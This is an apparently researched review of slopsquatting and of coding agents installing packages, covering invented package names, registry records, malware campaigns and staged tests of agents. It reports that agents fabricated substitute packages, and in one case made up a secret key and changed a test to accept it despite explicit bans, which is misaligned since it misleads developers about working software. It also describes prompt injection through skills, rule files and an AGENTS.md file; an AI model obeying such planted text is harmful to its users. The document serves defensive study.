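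Churilov found more invented names in Python than in JavaScript, whereas Spracklen and colleagues found the opposite. Churilov suggests that Python's less consistent naming may now cause more trouble. However, some of the gap could come from import names that Churilov failed to recognize, which would mostly raise the Python rate because JavaScript import statements normally use the package's own name.

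### Proposed causes

Nobody has established why models invent package names, but researchers have tested several explanations. Churilov suspects that models learn wrong names from tutorials and documentation that refer to a package by an informal name or by the name of one of its modules. Different companies train their models on similar public material, which could explain why five models make the same mistake. The `@ember/` names fit Churilov's explanation, since they refer to real modules found only inside Ember's main package.

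Models also mix up programming languages. Spracklen and colleagues found that 8.7% of the distinct invented Python names were real packages on npm. Zheng and colleagues excluded misused modules and traced 39% of the most frequently invented Rust names to other languages or platforms. By contrast, Spracklen's team found that almost none of the invented names belonged to packages that had disappeared from PyPI.

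Another possibility is that models know too little about new packages. All 16 models in the 2024 study invented Python package names more often on questions about subjects or packages popular in 2023 than on older ones, perhaps because their training data ended too early. But Churilov's models, whose training data almost certainly included 2023, also had higher rates on the same 2023 questions, so another reason may be that less has been written about newer subjects.

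Some invented package names seem made to fit the request. Li and Gao found that between 5% and 11% of invented names, depending on the model, were just a word from the question. An attacker could predict some of these by collecting common programming questions, without studying a model's past answers.

Few invented names look like typing errors. In the 2024 study, 13% of the distinct invented Python names were within two character changes of a real package, and 49% were at least six changes away. The 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented were closer to real ones, and 54 of them were only one change away. Some of this similarity is coincidence, because PyPI and npm together have about five million names and a short invented name is likely to resemble one.

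### Gaps in the evidence

The Spracklen questions have been public since January 2025, so newer models may have seen them during training, which could have lowered Churilov's rates. Churilov had no new set of questions to check this. Churilov also asked each question only once per model, ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, and missed packages in requirements files and in commands for tools such as uv. Some of DeepSeek's responses carried another model's name, so DeepSeek may have switched models during the test.

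The newest model in Churilov's test came out in March 2026, and no published study appears to have measured how often later models invent package names. More capable models may invent fewer, but Zheng and colleagues found no clear benefit from larger models in Rust.

The models in these experiments also answered from memory, without web search or other tools. A coding agent can look up a package before using it, or try to install it and see an error. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, gave agents projects that needed a package they could not obtain. In the first runs, the agents tried a normal installation and, when it failed, usually wrote a substitute themselves. Matter did not measure how often models invent names, but an agent that invented one would get the same kind of error, unless an attacker had already registered the name.

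## Registry records of what happens to invented names

Models invent package names often enough to make slopsquatting possible, but establishing whether attackers do it is harder. Registry records show when someone created a package and whether the registry later removed it as malware, but not why the publisher chose the name. To confirm a case, an investigator would need evidence that models were suggesting the name before the attacker registered it, and that someone then installed the package on a model's advice. No published case appears to have both kinds of evidence.

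### An accidental experiment

In April 2026 Churilov sent PyPI's security team and Socket, a security company, the list of names that all five tested models had invented. Churilov meant to keep the list private while they reviewed it, but the next day it ended up in a public code repository by mistake, and from there in an open research archive. It stayed public until November 7, but a third party's copy is still online.

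Churilov used the mistake to test whether publishing invented names attracts attackers. If it does, the published names should have been registered more often than similar unpublished ones. Churilov chose the groups and the main test before checking any registry, though the only evidence for the timing is Churilov's own records. The published group had 104 names, and the main comparison group had 128 unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented. Limiting the test to names of similar length and frequency left 87 published and 101 unpublished names.

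Nobody had registered any of the 87 published names, but two of the 101 unpublished names had been registered. Publication had no detectable effect, but the study could have missed a large one, because it had a good chance of detecting an effect only if publication raised the share of registered names from 1% to at least about 10.5%. Churilov also reports that the 95% confidence interval excludes an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points. Without the two registrations among the unpublished names, the same calculation would allow an increase of about four points.

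The published list may also have reached few attackers, since the archive recorded only 20 downloads. PyPI told Churilov that its naming rules and list of prohibited names blocked registration of all but 41 of the 100 or more PyPI names on the original list.

Outsiders registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) within about six months. One was among the 104 published names, and the other 24 were among the 2,178 unpublished names. Outsiders registered those 24 a median of 89 days after the list became public.

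Most of the 25 registrations remain unexplained. Churilov did not open the files in 22 of the packages. Another was an empty package whose publisher described it as a name reservation, and the one registered name from the published list also belonged to a package with no code. Researchers and companies register names to keep them away from attackers, so a registration alone is not evidence of an attack.

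The remaining package, on npm, did carry malware, and npm has since replaced it with a placeholder. It is the closest case in the registry records to a confirmed slopsquatting attack, because a model had produced the name before the attacker registered it. But the attacker may have found the name without a model, for example by publishing hundreds of plausible names at once. There is also no evidence that anyone installed the package because a model suggested it.

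### Names that had already carried malware

Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages before the test, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. Because those packages were real, their names are not among the 2,282 invented names and can't be counted as slopsquatting attacks alongside the one malicious registration.

Churilov calls such names natural targets for slopsquatting because models still suggest them after the malware is gone. The risk is probably lower on npm, which has put its own placeholder under each of the 13 names. Churilov does not report whether an outsider could register the ten PyPI names again.

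The earlier attackers may not have used a model to find these names. A typosquatter may have chosen a name that a model later produced, either because the model made a similar mistake or because it had learned the name from text about the malware.

### Two harmless packages

In late 2023 Bar Lanyado, then at Lasso Security, noticed that models often told people to install `huggingface-cli` from PyPI. The AI company Hugging Face has a command-line tool with that name, but it comes in a package called `huggingface_hub`. Lanyado published an empty package under the wrong name and a second package under a nonsense name. Nobody had a reason to install the second one, so its downloads roughly measured traffic from security scanners.

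In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado reports that `huggingface-cli` received more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads in three months. A news article, *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, gives a figure of more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024. If the package had been malicious, either number of downloads would have been a serious incident.

The downloads are weaker evidence about AI. The nonsense package helps separate scanners from other users, but it can't show where the other users got the name. Someone who knew the command `huggingface-cli` could easily have assumed the package had the same name, as many people do with `sklearn`. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* acknowledges that it is unclear whether the downloads came from generated code.

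Lanyado also found the install command with the wrong name in the README of a research project from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. A news report in the AI Incident Database identifies the project as GraphTranslator and attributes the error to bad advice from AI. That is plausible, but Lanyado's post does not show how the command got into the README. Once it was there, people could install the wrong package without using a model.

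Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, searched GitHub for `npx` commands that used npm packages nobody had published. `npx` downloads a package and runs it in one step. One such name, `react-codeshift`, appeared in more than 200 repositories. It seems to combine `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, two real tools for rewriting code automatically. Eriksen registered the name on January 14, 2026, before an attacker could.

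*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) traces the name `react-codeshift` to a single change to one repository in October 2025. The change added 47 AI-written skills, which are reusable instruction files that a coding agent loads as trusted guidance. At least two of them told the agent to run `react-codeshift`, and apparently nobody had checked that it existed.

Other people then copied the skills. Eriksen counted 237 repositories containing the name by the time he registered it. That total is approximate, since an image of his GitHub search shows 215 matching files. About 100 were copies that kept the file in its original place. One user had put the file in more than 30 repositories, and someone had translated it into Japanese. None of the repositories was a major project.

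The 237 repositories are therefore evidence that the name was invented once and then spread. When a skill includes the name, an attacker does not need a model to keep repeating it, because every agent that follows the skill's instructions will request it, even if its own model would never have invented it.

The package had about 74 downloads on the day Eriksen published it, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. He says unused packages normally get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from mirrors and scanners, and none after that. He concludes that the later downloads came from agents following the skills. This is a reasonable inference, but there were only 12 later downloads, and npm's counts don't identify who or what made them. A late scanner or a person trying the command would be counted the same way.

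Eriksen had also registered 14 other missing packages that he found in documentation and scripts on npm. According to Aikido (2026), these received 121,539 downloads in about six months, or very roughly 50 per name per day. Some of those downloads came from scanners, and nobody has shown that models invented the names. Still, the total suggests that instructions written for people and build systems can send far more traffic to an unclaimed name than the skills sent to `react-codeshift`.

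### Reported slopsquatting campaigns

Security companies have described several malware campaigns as slopsquatting. The best known is PhantomRaven, a group of npm packages that looked harmless but fetched code from an outside server during installation. Koi Security (2025) counted 126 packages with more than 86,000 downloads, and wrote that the attackers chose the names to exploit models' tendency to invent package names.

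Koi Security's main example is `unused-imports`, which resembles the real package `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. An AI assistant might well suggest the shorter name, but the company does not report testing whether any model does. It also says that some victims installed the packages on AI advice, but does not show how it knows this.

The names have explanations other than slopsquatting. Misal and Raj (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs, identified 88 more packages in *The Return of PhantomRaven*. They too call the campaign slopsquatting, but they say the attacker chose one group of names hoping that developers would leave out the prefix of a real package, a mistake people were making long before they had AI assistants. Other names imitated a company's private packages, which points to dependency confusion.

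*PhantomRaven* (2025), by Sonatype, another security company, describes the packages as imitations of brands such as Adobe and Airbnb and does not mention invented names. It also reports that one package jumped from version 1.0.3 to 99.0.0. Such a high version number helps in dependency confusion, where the attacker's package competes with a real one of the same name, but not in slopsquatting, where no other package has that name.

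The purpose of the campaign is disputed. The packages' author told Endor Labs that they were security research, meant to show companies that they were vulnerable and to support bug bounty claims. Misal and Raj object that the packages collected much more information than such a test needs, carried no notice that they were research, and came from a changing set of accounts. The author could also have replaced the code on the outside server at any time. Misal and Raj softened their article after talking to the author, and they note that the packages do not appear to have sent out any passwords or tokens.

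OSV's public malware record for the main example, *Malicious code in unused-imports (npm)* (2025), describes the code as designed to steal tokens and doesn't mention AI. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, an article for Aikido, Durnas is more careful than Koi Security. Durnas thinks slopsquatting is already happening, but concedes that Aikido can't prove what attackers intended with the names. `unused-imports` still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. Durnas lists AI recommendations as one possible cause, along with old documentation and projects that already depended on the package.

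The evidence is even weaker for a campaign that put more than 700 malicious packages on npm in August 2026. The headline of OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* presents AI slopsquatting as a fact, but the article says only that the names "appear" to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) describes an attacker who automatically combined a few recurring terms with other words, which explains the names without assuming that a model invented them.

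All these packages were dangerous to install, whatever the reason for their names, but the reason matters when choosing a defense. A filter for names that models invent would do little against an attacker who imitates private packages or joins words at random.

### A rough estimate of the risk

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave at least one invented name in 2.34% of its answers. If 1.1% of those names had since been registered, roughly one answer in 3,900 would name a newly registered package.

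This calculation counts one invented name per affected answer, although some answers contain more. It applies a registration share from all five models to Haiku alone, and assumes that real users ask questions like those in the test. The 1.1% is the share of names registered after about six months. None had been registered when the models produced them.

The most important assumption is that registration is unrelated to how often models suggest a name. An attacker would have good reason to choose the common ones. In Churilov's data, the 104 names shared by all five models came up an average of about 26 times each, compared with fewer than two for the other names. Registering five typical names from the shared list would cover about 2% of all mentions of invented names and nearly double the estimate. So far there is no sign that attackers are targeting common names, since only one of the 104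 was registered and that package was empty.

Newly registered packages may also be harmless, and only one of the 25 is known to have carried malware. Counting only that one lowers the estimate to about one answer in 100,000, which could be too low because Churilov did not inspect most of the other packages. A malicious package must also still be online when someone follows the model's advice. Neither estimate includes names that had carried malware before the test, or real packages that attackers have taken over.

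## Controlled tests of agents that install packages

Registry records rarely show who installed a malicious package or why. Researchers can observe installation directly by giving a coding agent a prepared project and recording what it installs. In the most detailed test of this kind, published in July 2026, Bagmar and Saraf tampered with the setup instructions of small projects and counted how often agents noticed the changes.

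### Projects with altered instructions

Bagmar and Saraf assume an attacker who can change a project's documentation or settings files but can't access the developer's computer. The attacker might, for example, propose a small README edit that nobody reads closely. To imitate this, they built twelve scenarios, each a working Python project with a planted problem. The problem was a wrong package name in six scenarios and an untrusted index in three. The other three used a package version with a known security flaw, a build file that pointed pip to another index, and an error message that recommended an unrelated package.

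Every agent received the same request to read the project's files, install everything it needed with uv, and check that the main module loaded. The request did not mention security. Bagmar and Saraf tried nine combinations of model and harness:

- Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code
- Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 in Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent
- GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4-mini in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent
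- Cursor on its automatic setting, which chooses a model for each request without saying which

Bagmar and Saraf ran each combination through most scenarios ten times. For the version scenario and four of the name scenarios, they used ten different packages and ran each one three times.

An agent counted as catching an attack only if it avoided the bad package or warned about it before starting the installation. A later warning counted as a failure, because a package can run the attacker's code as soon as it is installed. This rule greatly affects the results. In the four name scenarios with ten packages each, agents tried to install the wrong name in 91 of 1,080 runs, but in 68 of those they later corrected or reported the mistake.

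The later corrections came after the installations had failed because nobody had registered the wrong names. The error gave the agent a reason to check the name again. If an attacker had registered the names, the installations would have succeeded, and the agent might never have rechecked them.

### Names, sources and versions

The table shows how often agents caught the main attacks before installation. Each column adds together all the models that ran in that harness.

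| Attack | Claude Code | Copilot | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling | 89 of 90 | 60 of 60 | 90 of 90 | 29 of 30 |
| Plausible spelling variant | 72 of 90 | 55 of 60 | 88 of 90 | 2 of 30 |
| Dependency confusion | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 | 3 of 30 | 2 of 10 |
| Untrusted index, local address | 13 of 30 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Untrusted index, public address | 10 of 30 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
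| Untrusted index, hidden in requirements file | 13 of 30 | 3 of 20 | 9 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Version with a known flaw | 0 of 90 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 30 |

Agents nearly always caught obvious misspellings. They more often missed plausible variants, mostly names with a changed separator, such as `plotwellcharts` for `plotwell-charts`. Each of the ten variants was missed by at least one combination of agent and model. More capable models were not always safer. In Claude Code, Sonnet missed a variant 11 times out of 30, while the smaller Haiku did so 7 times.

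Agents also missed misspellings more often when the README gave an innocent-sounding reason for them, and Cursor caught only 13 of 30. Large numbers of misspellings did not reliably make agents suspicious either. When a requirements file contained 377 of them, three combinations gave a warning every time and three never did.

Untrusted indexes were a much bigger problem. Only Opus in Claude Code caught all three versions of the attack in every run. With the local index, it downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it, and found code that searched for passwords and keys and sent them elsewhere. In a run where it missed the attack, Sonnet reported that setup was complete without ever opening the package. Opus's method worked partly because the harmful code was easy to read, and a real attacker would probably hide it better.

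Bagmar and Saraf suggest that models recognize bad names because security warnings list so many of them, whereas adding an index is routine and rarely malicious. They did not test this explanation.

The dependency confusion scenario used a project that needed a private package from an extra index. That index also offered a fake version 99 of pytest, a popular testing tool. An agent that installed everything together got the fake, because both pip and uv would choose it over the real pytest by default.

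Claude Code and Copilot caught this attack in all ten runs with each model tested, while Codex and Cursor mostly missed it. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the difference to the harness in one place and to the model family in another. Their data can't show which explanation is right, because no OpenAI model ran in Claude Code or Copilot and no Claude model ran in Codex. Some of the successes may also have been luck, because models sometimes installed the private package separately to avoid version conflicts, not because they suspected an attack.

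The scenario also reverses the usual dependency confusion attack, because the fake imitated a public package and came from the private index. The perfect scores therefore don't show that Claude Code or Copilot would resist an attack like Alex Birsan's.

All nine combinations installed the vulnerable versions in each of their 30 runs, 270 in total. Opus named the flaw afterward in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot, and the other models never mentioned it. These failures are less serious than installing from an attacker's index. The project's own file specified that exact version, and a known flaw does nothing at installation, so a developer who reads a warning afterward still has time to upgrade.

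The agents did best with the error message, which instructed them to install a real but unrelated package. None installed it in any of the 90 runs. They noticed that the package was not in the project's list of requirements, or that the project already contained the module the package was supposed to supply. In some Codex runs, the project's own module loaded normally, so the agent never saw the message.

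Agents did follow malicious program output in *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), where their task involved a live service under an attacker's control. The attacker used the service's responses to request an untrusted package, and the agents installed it or added it to the project in all 300 trials. GPT-5.4-mini, which was tested in both studies, refused every time in Codex with Bagmar and Saraf's error message but complied every time in the simple research harness used for *CARI*. The studies used different attacks and different harnesses, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

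### The same model in two harnesses

Bagmar and Saraf ran Opus 4.8 on the same project in two harnesses to separate the effect of the harness from that of the model. The model caught the untrusted package index at a local address in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code, but in 9 of 30 in Copilot. If the harness made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about once in 9,000 experiments.

Whether Sonnet 4.6 did better in Claude Code or Copilot depended on the attack. When the untrusted index had a public address, Sonnet caught it in none of 10 runs in Claude Code and in all 10 in Copilot. On plausible variants and misspellings with an innocent-sounding reason, it caught 37 of 60 in Claude Code and 55 of 60 in Copilot. But it caught the altered build file in all 10 Claude Code runs and in none of the Copilot runs.

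Bagmar and Saraf think that Claude Code helped because it stops for approval before running a command, which gives the model a chance to act if it has detected something suspicious. They credit Copilot's success with the public address to built-in instructions that stress security. The first explanation is doubtful because nobody was present to approve anything during the tests, and an approval request normally pauses the program after the model has chosen its command. The harnesses also differ in their tools and in how they present results to the model. The experiment is good evidence that the harness matters, but it doesn't show which part is responsible.

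Developers often run a package index on their own machines, so an agent could reasonably trust one at a local address. Bagmar and Saraf left this scenario out of a later test for that reason, and some of Copilot's 21 misses may be due to that reasonable trust. The public address is closer to a real attack, and there the difference between the harnesses was even larger, although each harness had only ten runs.

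### npm and Cargo

Bagmar and Saraf repeated some of the attacks on npm and on Cargo, the package manager for Rust. They used Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 in Codex.

The agents again installed packages from untrusted sources. Sonnet and GPT-5.5 installed the fake package from an untrusted index every time and gave no warning. Opus refused to install it only when an npm index had a public address. With a local npm index, and in the Cargo test, Opus installed the package and warned afterward.

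By then the harmful code had already run, because the npm package used an install script and the Cargo package used a similar build step. The tests took place in June 2026, a month before npm began blocking install scripts by default. The same npm attack could now run only once the project loaded the package, so a warning right after installation could come in time.

There is less evidence on names, with only one misspelling tested on each registry. Opus caught the one on npm, while Sonnet and GPT-5.5 installed the wrong package. Bagmar and Saraf credit all three models with catching the one on Cargo, but no package had that name, and Sonnet and GPT-5.5 corrected it only after the build failed. Under the rule used for the Python names, both models would have failed.

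In another experiment, Opus and GPT-5.5 were directly asked to install 20 vulnerable versions from each of the three registries, and both installed all of them. Npm prints a security warning after an installation, which Opus passed on in all 20 cases and GPT-5.5 in only one. Pip and Cargo print no such warning, and neither model added one.

Opus's failure to mention the flaws in the Python packages is surprising, because it had named them in 28 of 30 runs in the main test. In that test it had to read the versions in a project file, while here the request specified them. Whether a model mentions a flaw it can identify can evidently depend on how the user words the task.

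### Staged projects and newer models

Many of these figures are imprecise because the samples are small. An agent that catches an attack in 6 of 10 runs could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 31% to 83%. More runs of the same project would narrow that range but would not show how the agent handles a different project. Most of the attacks on sources appeared in only one project each, so an agent that failed ten times may have failed because of one particular README.

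The agents also worked unsupervised. Each had a single request to complete and could not ask the user questions, and the harnesses ran commands without a person's approval. Some people use agents in a similar way, but Anthropic did not make its automated reviewer the default in Claude Code until August, after the tests. Bagmar and Saraf did not test people on the same projects, so their results can't show that agents are easier to fool than people, who might well miss an unfamiliar index too.

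False alarms seem to have been rare. Agents installed the right packages in a few ordinary projects without unnecessary warnings, but there were too few projects to give a useful error rate. Bagmar and Saraf also found that security prompts and an automatic check before installation each caught many of the attacks that agents otherwise missed.

All the models in the study are now at least six months old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the twelve scenarios with newer ones. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, but without an attacker. They gave it 60 programming tasks, three times each, and let it choose the packages. It added the expected package in 146 runs, and in 42 of those (29%) it specified an outdated version.

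None of those 42 involved PyPI or npm. On both registries, the agent usually ran a command that looked up the latest release, or accepted any recent version. It did worst with GitHub Actions, where it wrote versions from memory and they were outdated in all 30 runs. An outdated version does not necessarily have a security flaw, so the 29% is not comparable with the earlier failures. Still, the results suggest that on PyPI and npm the danger comes mainly from old versions already written into a project, and less from the agent's own choices. The npm evidence comes from only nine runs.

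Other recent work suggests that the harness still matters. In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) hid malicious code in projects instead of packages, and found that the attack's success rate varied across commercial harnesses.

### Invented and recommended packages

Bagmar and Saraf mostly studied package names that someone else had supplied to the agent. They tested for invented names only once, with a project that used the Python library Celery but didn't say which package to install. All seven models gave the right name every time. This was an easy case, because Celery is well known and its package has the same name as the library.

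In *Slopsquatting*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Park (2025) set harder tasks. Park had a model write 100 web-development assignments that called for several of the latest Python libraries, then gave the assignments to eleven models. Most answers contained no invented packages, but some contained several. Park then took the ten assignments that produced the most invented packages and ran them by hand in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

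According to Park, coding agents invented about half as many package names as the models did alone. Cursor invented even fewer when it had three added tools, including web search and up-to-date documentation. All three agents still sometimes included packages that did not exist.

The reduction is hard to interpret because Park chose the ten worst assignments. Results chosen for being extreme tend to be less extreme in a repeat test, so the number of invented names would probably have fallen somewhat even if the agents had been no better than the models.

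Another flaw was that the model that wrote the assignments sometimes made up libraries itself, so an agent might be told to use the latest version of a library that had never existed. Park prints five of the assignments with an agent's answer to each. The answers contain eleven missing packages, eight of them named in the assignments. The test therefore measures whether agents question false instructions more than how often they invent names unprompted, though a careful agent should have noticed the problem.

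Park also counted at least one real import name, from a widely used monitoring library, as invented. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Churilov found that newer models still invent names when they answer from memory, but there is little evidence on how often current agents do so when they can search the web or see an installation fail.

An attacker can also try to steer a model toward a particular package. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) altered skills so that models would recommend the attacker's package during ordinary programming tasks. They tested five open models on four sets of Python questions. The models included the package in 21% to 100% of their answers, depending on the model and the question set. The largest model was among the easiest to steer, including the package in at least 62% of its answers on every set.

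These rates are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. Liu and colleagues tuned the main attack only for success and did not require the altered skills to look innocent. The models were small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters, and they only wrote code. A commercial agent might reject the package at installation. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) studies a similar attack that uses the shared rule files in which programmers give agents standing instructions.

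### Packages that agents cannot obtain

Agents don't always stop when a package fails to install. Matter built projects that needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to get. In one, the package was on a private server and the agent had no password, and in another, it was on a company network the agent couldn't reach. Each project's tests could pass only if the agent wrote a substitute for the package or changed the tests, so Matter counted every pass as a fabrication.

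The main tests ran Qwen3.5-Plus in SetupX, a research harness for setting up software projects. Without a rule against substitutes, the agent fabricated the package in all 16 runs. When Matter added an explicit ban to its instructions, it still did so in 15 of 24 runs. In some runs, the agent considered the ban and then found a way around it. In one, it recalled that it must not create a substitute, then created one anyway and wrote, "This is the expected environment setup, not a test workaround."

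A ban in the project's documentation helped even less, partly because many agents never opened the file. Agents fabricated the package in 21 of 24 runs with this ban and in all 24 runs without it.

A fabricated package leads the developer to believe the software works when a necessary part of it is fake. This is not an attack, since no outsider's code runs. But Matter's first runs suggest how an attacker could exploit the same situation, because the agents tried a normal installation before writing a substitute. If an outsider had registered the private package's name on PyPI, the agents would probably have installed the outsider's package. Matter did not test this.

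Fabrication also occurred in a real project. Matter added a security check that required a secret key, but did not give the agent the key. The agent searched for the key, tried to guess it, and then made one up. It wrote a package that returned the false key and changed the test to accept it. In three other real projects, Matter removed a publicly available component, and the agent restored it correctly each time.

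Matter then built a simpler harness to find out what would make agents stop. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended in fabrication.

| What Matter added | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| The general policy and the reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| A policy that also banned substitutes | 14 | 3 |
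| The policy with the ban, and the reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| A ban in the agent's main instructions | 3 | 0 |
| The ban in the main instructions, the reporting tool, and an automatic stop after a report | 0 | 0 |

The reporting tool did not help by itself, and neither model ever used it. Agents most reliably stopped fabricating when they had both a clear ban and an easy way to give up. With only the ban in its main instructions, Qwen fabricated the package in 3 of 16 runs, but in the other 13 it kept trying until it reached the 60-step limit. Each figure comes from only two projects, so small differences between rows mean little.

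The harness affected these results too. Matter tried the most successful combination with Qwen in SetupX and in Repo2Run, another research harness. When the agents had to report problems by writing a text command, the tests still passed in 7 of 16 SetupX runs and all 16 Repo2Run runs. When Matter gave them a proper reporting tool, as in the simpler harness, the number of passing runs fell to zero in SetupX but only to 13 in Repo2Run. Repo2Run kept reminding its agent to get the tests to pass. After Matter removed the reminder and replaced the main instructions with ones that put less weight on passing, the agent reported the problem in all 16 runs.

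## Observations of deployed agents as targets

Staged tests can't show how agents behave in ordinary work or whether attackers target them. Evidence on these questions comes from studies of the code that agents contribute to public projects and from security companies' reports of attacks aimed at agents. The attack reports are easy to misread, because an attack may be reported even if no agent tried to install the malicious package, the installation failed, or the code ran without causing harm.

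### Dependency choices in public projects

In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) examined 117,062 changes to the dependencies of 2,807 popular GitHub projects. The changes came from pull requests (proposed code changes), of which agents wrote 33,596 and people wrote 6,618. For each package added or updated, the team checked whether the chosen version had a security flaw that was already public.

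| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Versions already known to be vulnerable | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Vulnerable versions that needed a major upgrade to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that fixed a known vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect (fixes minus vulnerable versions) | −98 | +1,316 |

When agents chose a vulnerable version, a safe one already existed 87% of the time. Agents were also more likely to choose a version that only a major upgrade could fix, and such upgrades often break existing code. One possible reason is that the agents wrote old version numbers from memory, but the study did not test this.

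The net effect counts critical and minor flaws equally, and it depends on how many changes each group made. People's pull requests averaged almost ten dependency changes, and agents' averaged fewer than two. People made 1,149 more fixes than agents and 265 fewer vulnerable choices, so most of the 1,414-point gap comes from fixes.

The number of fixes depends heavily on the task. A maintainer clearing security warnings can make dozens of fixes, while an agent asked to add a button may have nothing to fix. Singla and colleagues don't know whether the agents and humans had similar tasks, so they present the human figures only as context. The comparison of 2.46% with 1.64% is less sensitive to this problem, but a few pull requests with very long dependency lists could still affect it.

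These were also flaws in genuine packages, not attacks, and projects did not accept every pull request. Agents proposed risky versions somewhat more often than people did, but the figures do not show that anyone exploited the flaws.

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) used the same collection of pull requests but covered fewer languages. Of 26,760 pull requests by agents, 29.5% imported a library and only 1.3% added a new dependency. Agents specified a version for 75% of the dependencies they added. If agents add packages this rarely, an attacker has few chances to get a malicious one into an existing project.

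The 1.3% figure may be too low. Twist and Zhang counted 2,128 added dependencies, while the percentages in the other study imply about 24,000. Differences in the languages covered explain some of that gap. But Twist and Zhang's JavaScript and TypeScript result also looks odd, since 38% of those pull requests imported outside packages and only 9 of 7,480 added a dependency. Those nine added about ten packages each, as a new project would. The script that searched the changes may have missed single packages added to an existing dependency list.

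Both studies cover agents from 2025 or earlier and include only what ended up in a pull request. If an agent installed a package, tried it and dropped it, the package's code could have run without leaving a trace in the data.

### Install commands for packages nobody owned

A 2026 field test recorded installations as they happened. Researchers at an Israeli startup examined `llms.txt` files, which companies put on their websites to help language models find and use their documentation. According to Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026), they scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 of the files. Of these, 120, each on a different site, pointed to a package or web domain that nobody had registered. Ars Technica's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned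 code inside corporate networks* (2026) reports 227 install commands that pointed to unregistered packages or domains.

The researchers registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when they ran. The first contact came within an hour, from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. The packages also recorded which programs had started each installation, and these included Claude, Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes.

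This is much stronger evidence than download counts. Agents in real companies installed packages that no one had vetted, and the code ran. The test was harmless by design, and there is no sign that an attacker had used the same names.

The results don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents read the files and installed nothing. They also don't show that people would have done better. As with `react-codeshift`, the names came from written instructions, not from the model. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, told an interviewer that agents treat a vendor's documentation as ground truth, and that the people supervising them don't question it either.

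### Packages written to attract agents

The companies in the field test had made an honest mistake, whereas the attackers behind PromptMink, a malware campaign on npm, wrote persuasive documentation of their own. Pezo (2026) describes the campaign in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, written for the security company ReversingLabs, which found more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months.

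Some of the packages were bait. They offered working functions for cryptocurrency projects, contained no malicious code, and had READMEs that advertised how well they worked. They also depended on other packages, a few of which stole passwords and keys. When npm removed one of the malicious packages in October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and changed the bait to use it. The bait kept any reputation it had built up, and an agent that inspected only the bait would have found no malicious code.

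Pezo thinks the documentation was meant for coding agents that search for a package to fit a task. An attacker can test the wording on the same model that the victims use, which someone trying to fool a person can't do. The theory is plausible, but good documentation attracts people too, and Pezo has only two examples of agents using the packages.

In one case, an agent wrote in January 2026 on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, that a bait package had a function it needed to create a cryptocurrency. In the other case, a February change to a crypto-trading project added the same package, and the project's records list Claude Opus as a co-author of the change. The co-author listing doesn't show who chose the package, since the developer may have asked for it by name.

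Pezo says that the trading project ran the malicious code and exposed its user's wallets, but does not report any stolen money. Pezo also gives no number of human victims, so the claim that the campaign fooled agents more successfully than it fooled people is unsupported.

ReversingLabs attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group. Its reasons include the group's interest in cryptocurrency, the group's usual hosting service, similar server addresses, and the group's patience in developing one package for six months. Other attackers could imitate most of these habits, but the packages also overlap with packages from other campaigns that researchers have linked to North Korea.

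CSO Online (2026) covered PromptMink in May and described attacks on invented package names as still "on the horizon". An attacker who can get a model to recommend a real package doesn't need to predict which names it will invent.

### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

Attackers can also instruct an agent directly. Many coding agents look for an instruction file, often called `AGENTS.md`, in the folder where they start, and treat its contents as rules for the task. On October 22, 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a malicious one in a customer's Downloads folder. It looked like ordinary engineering notes but told the agent to install an npm package that researchers had already identified as malware.

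The customer's agent tried to install the package, but Forever Security's monitoring software blocked it before any code ran, and there was no known harm. The package was already known to be malicious, so a simple check against a list of malware could also have stopped it.

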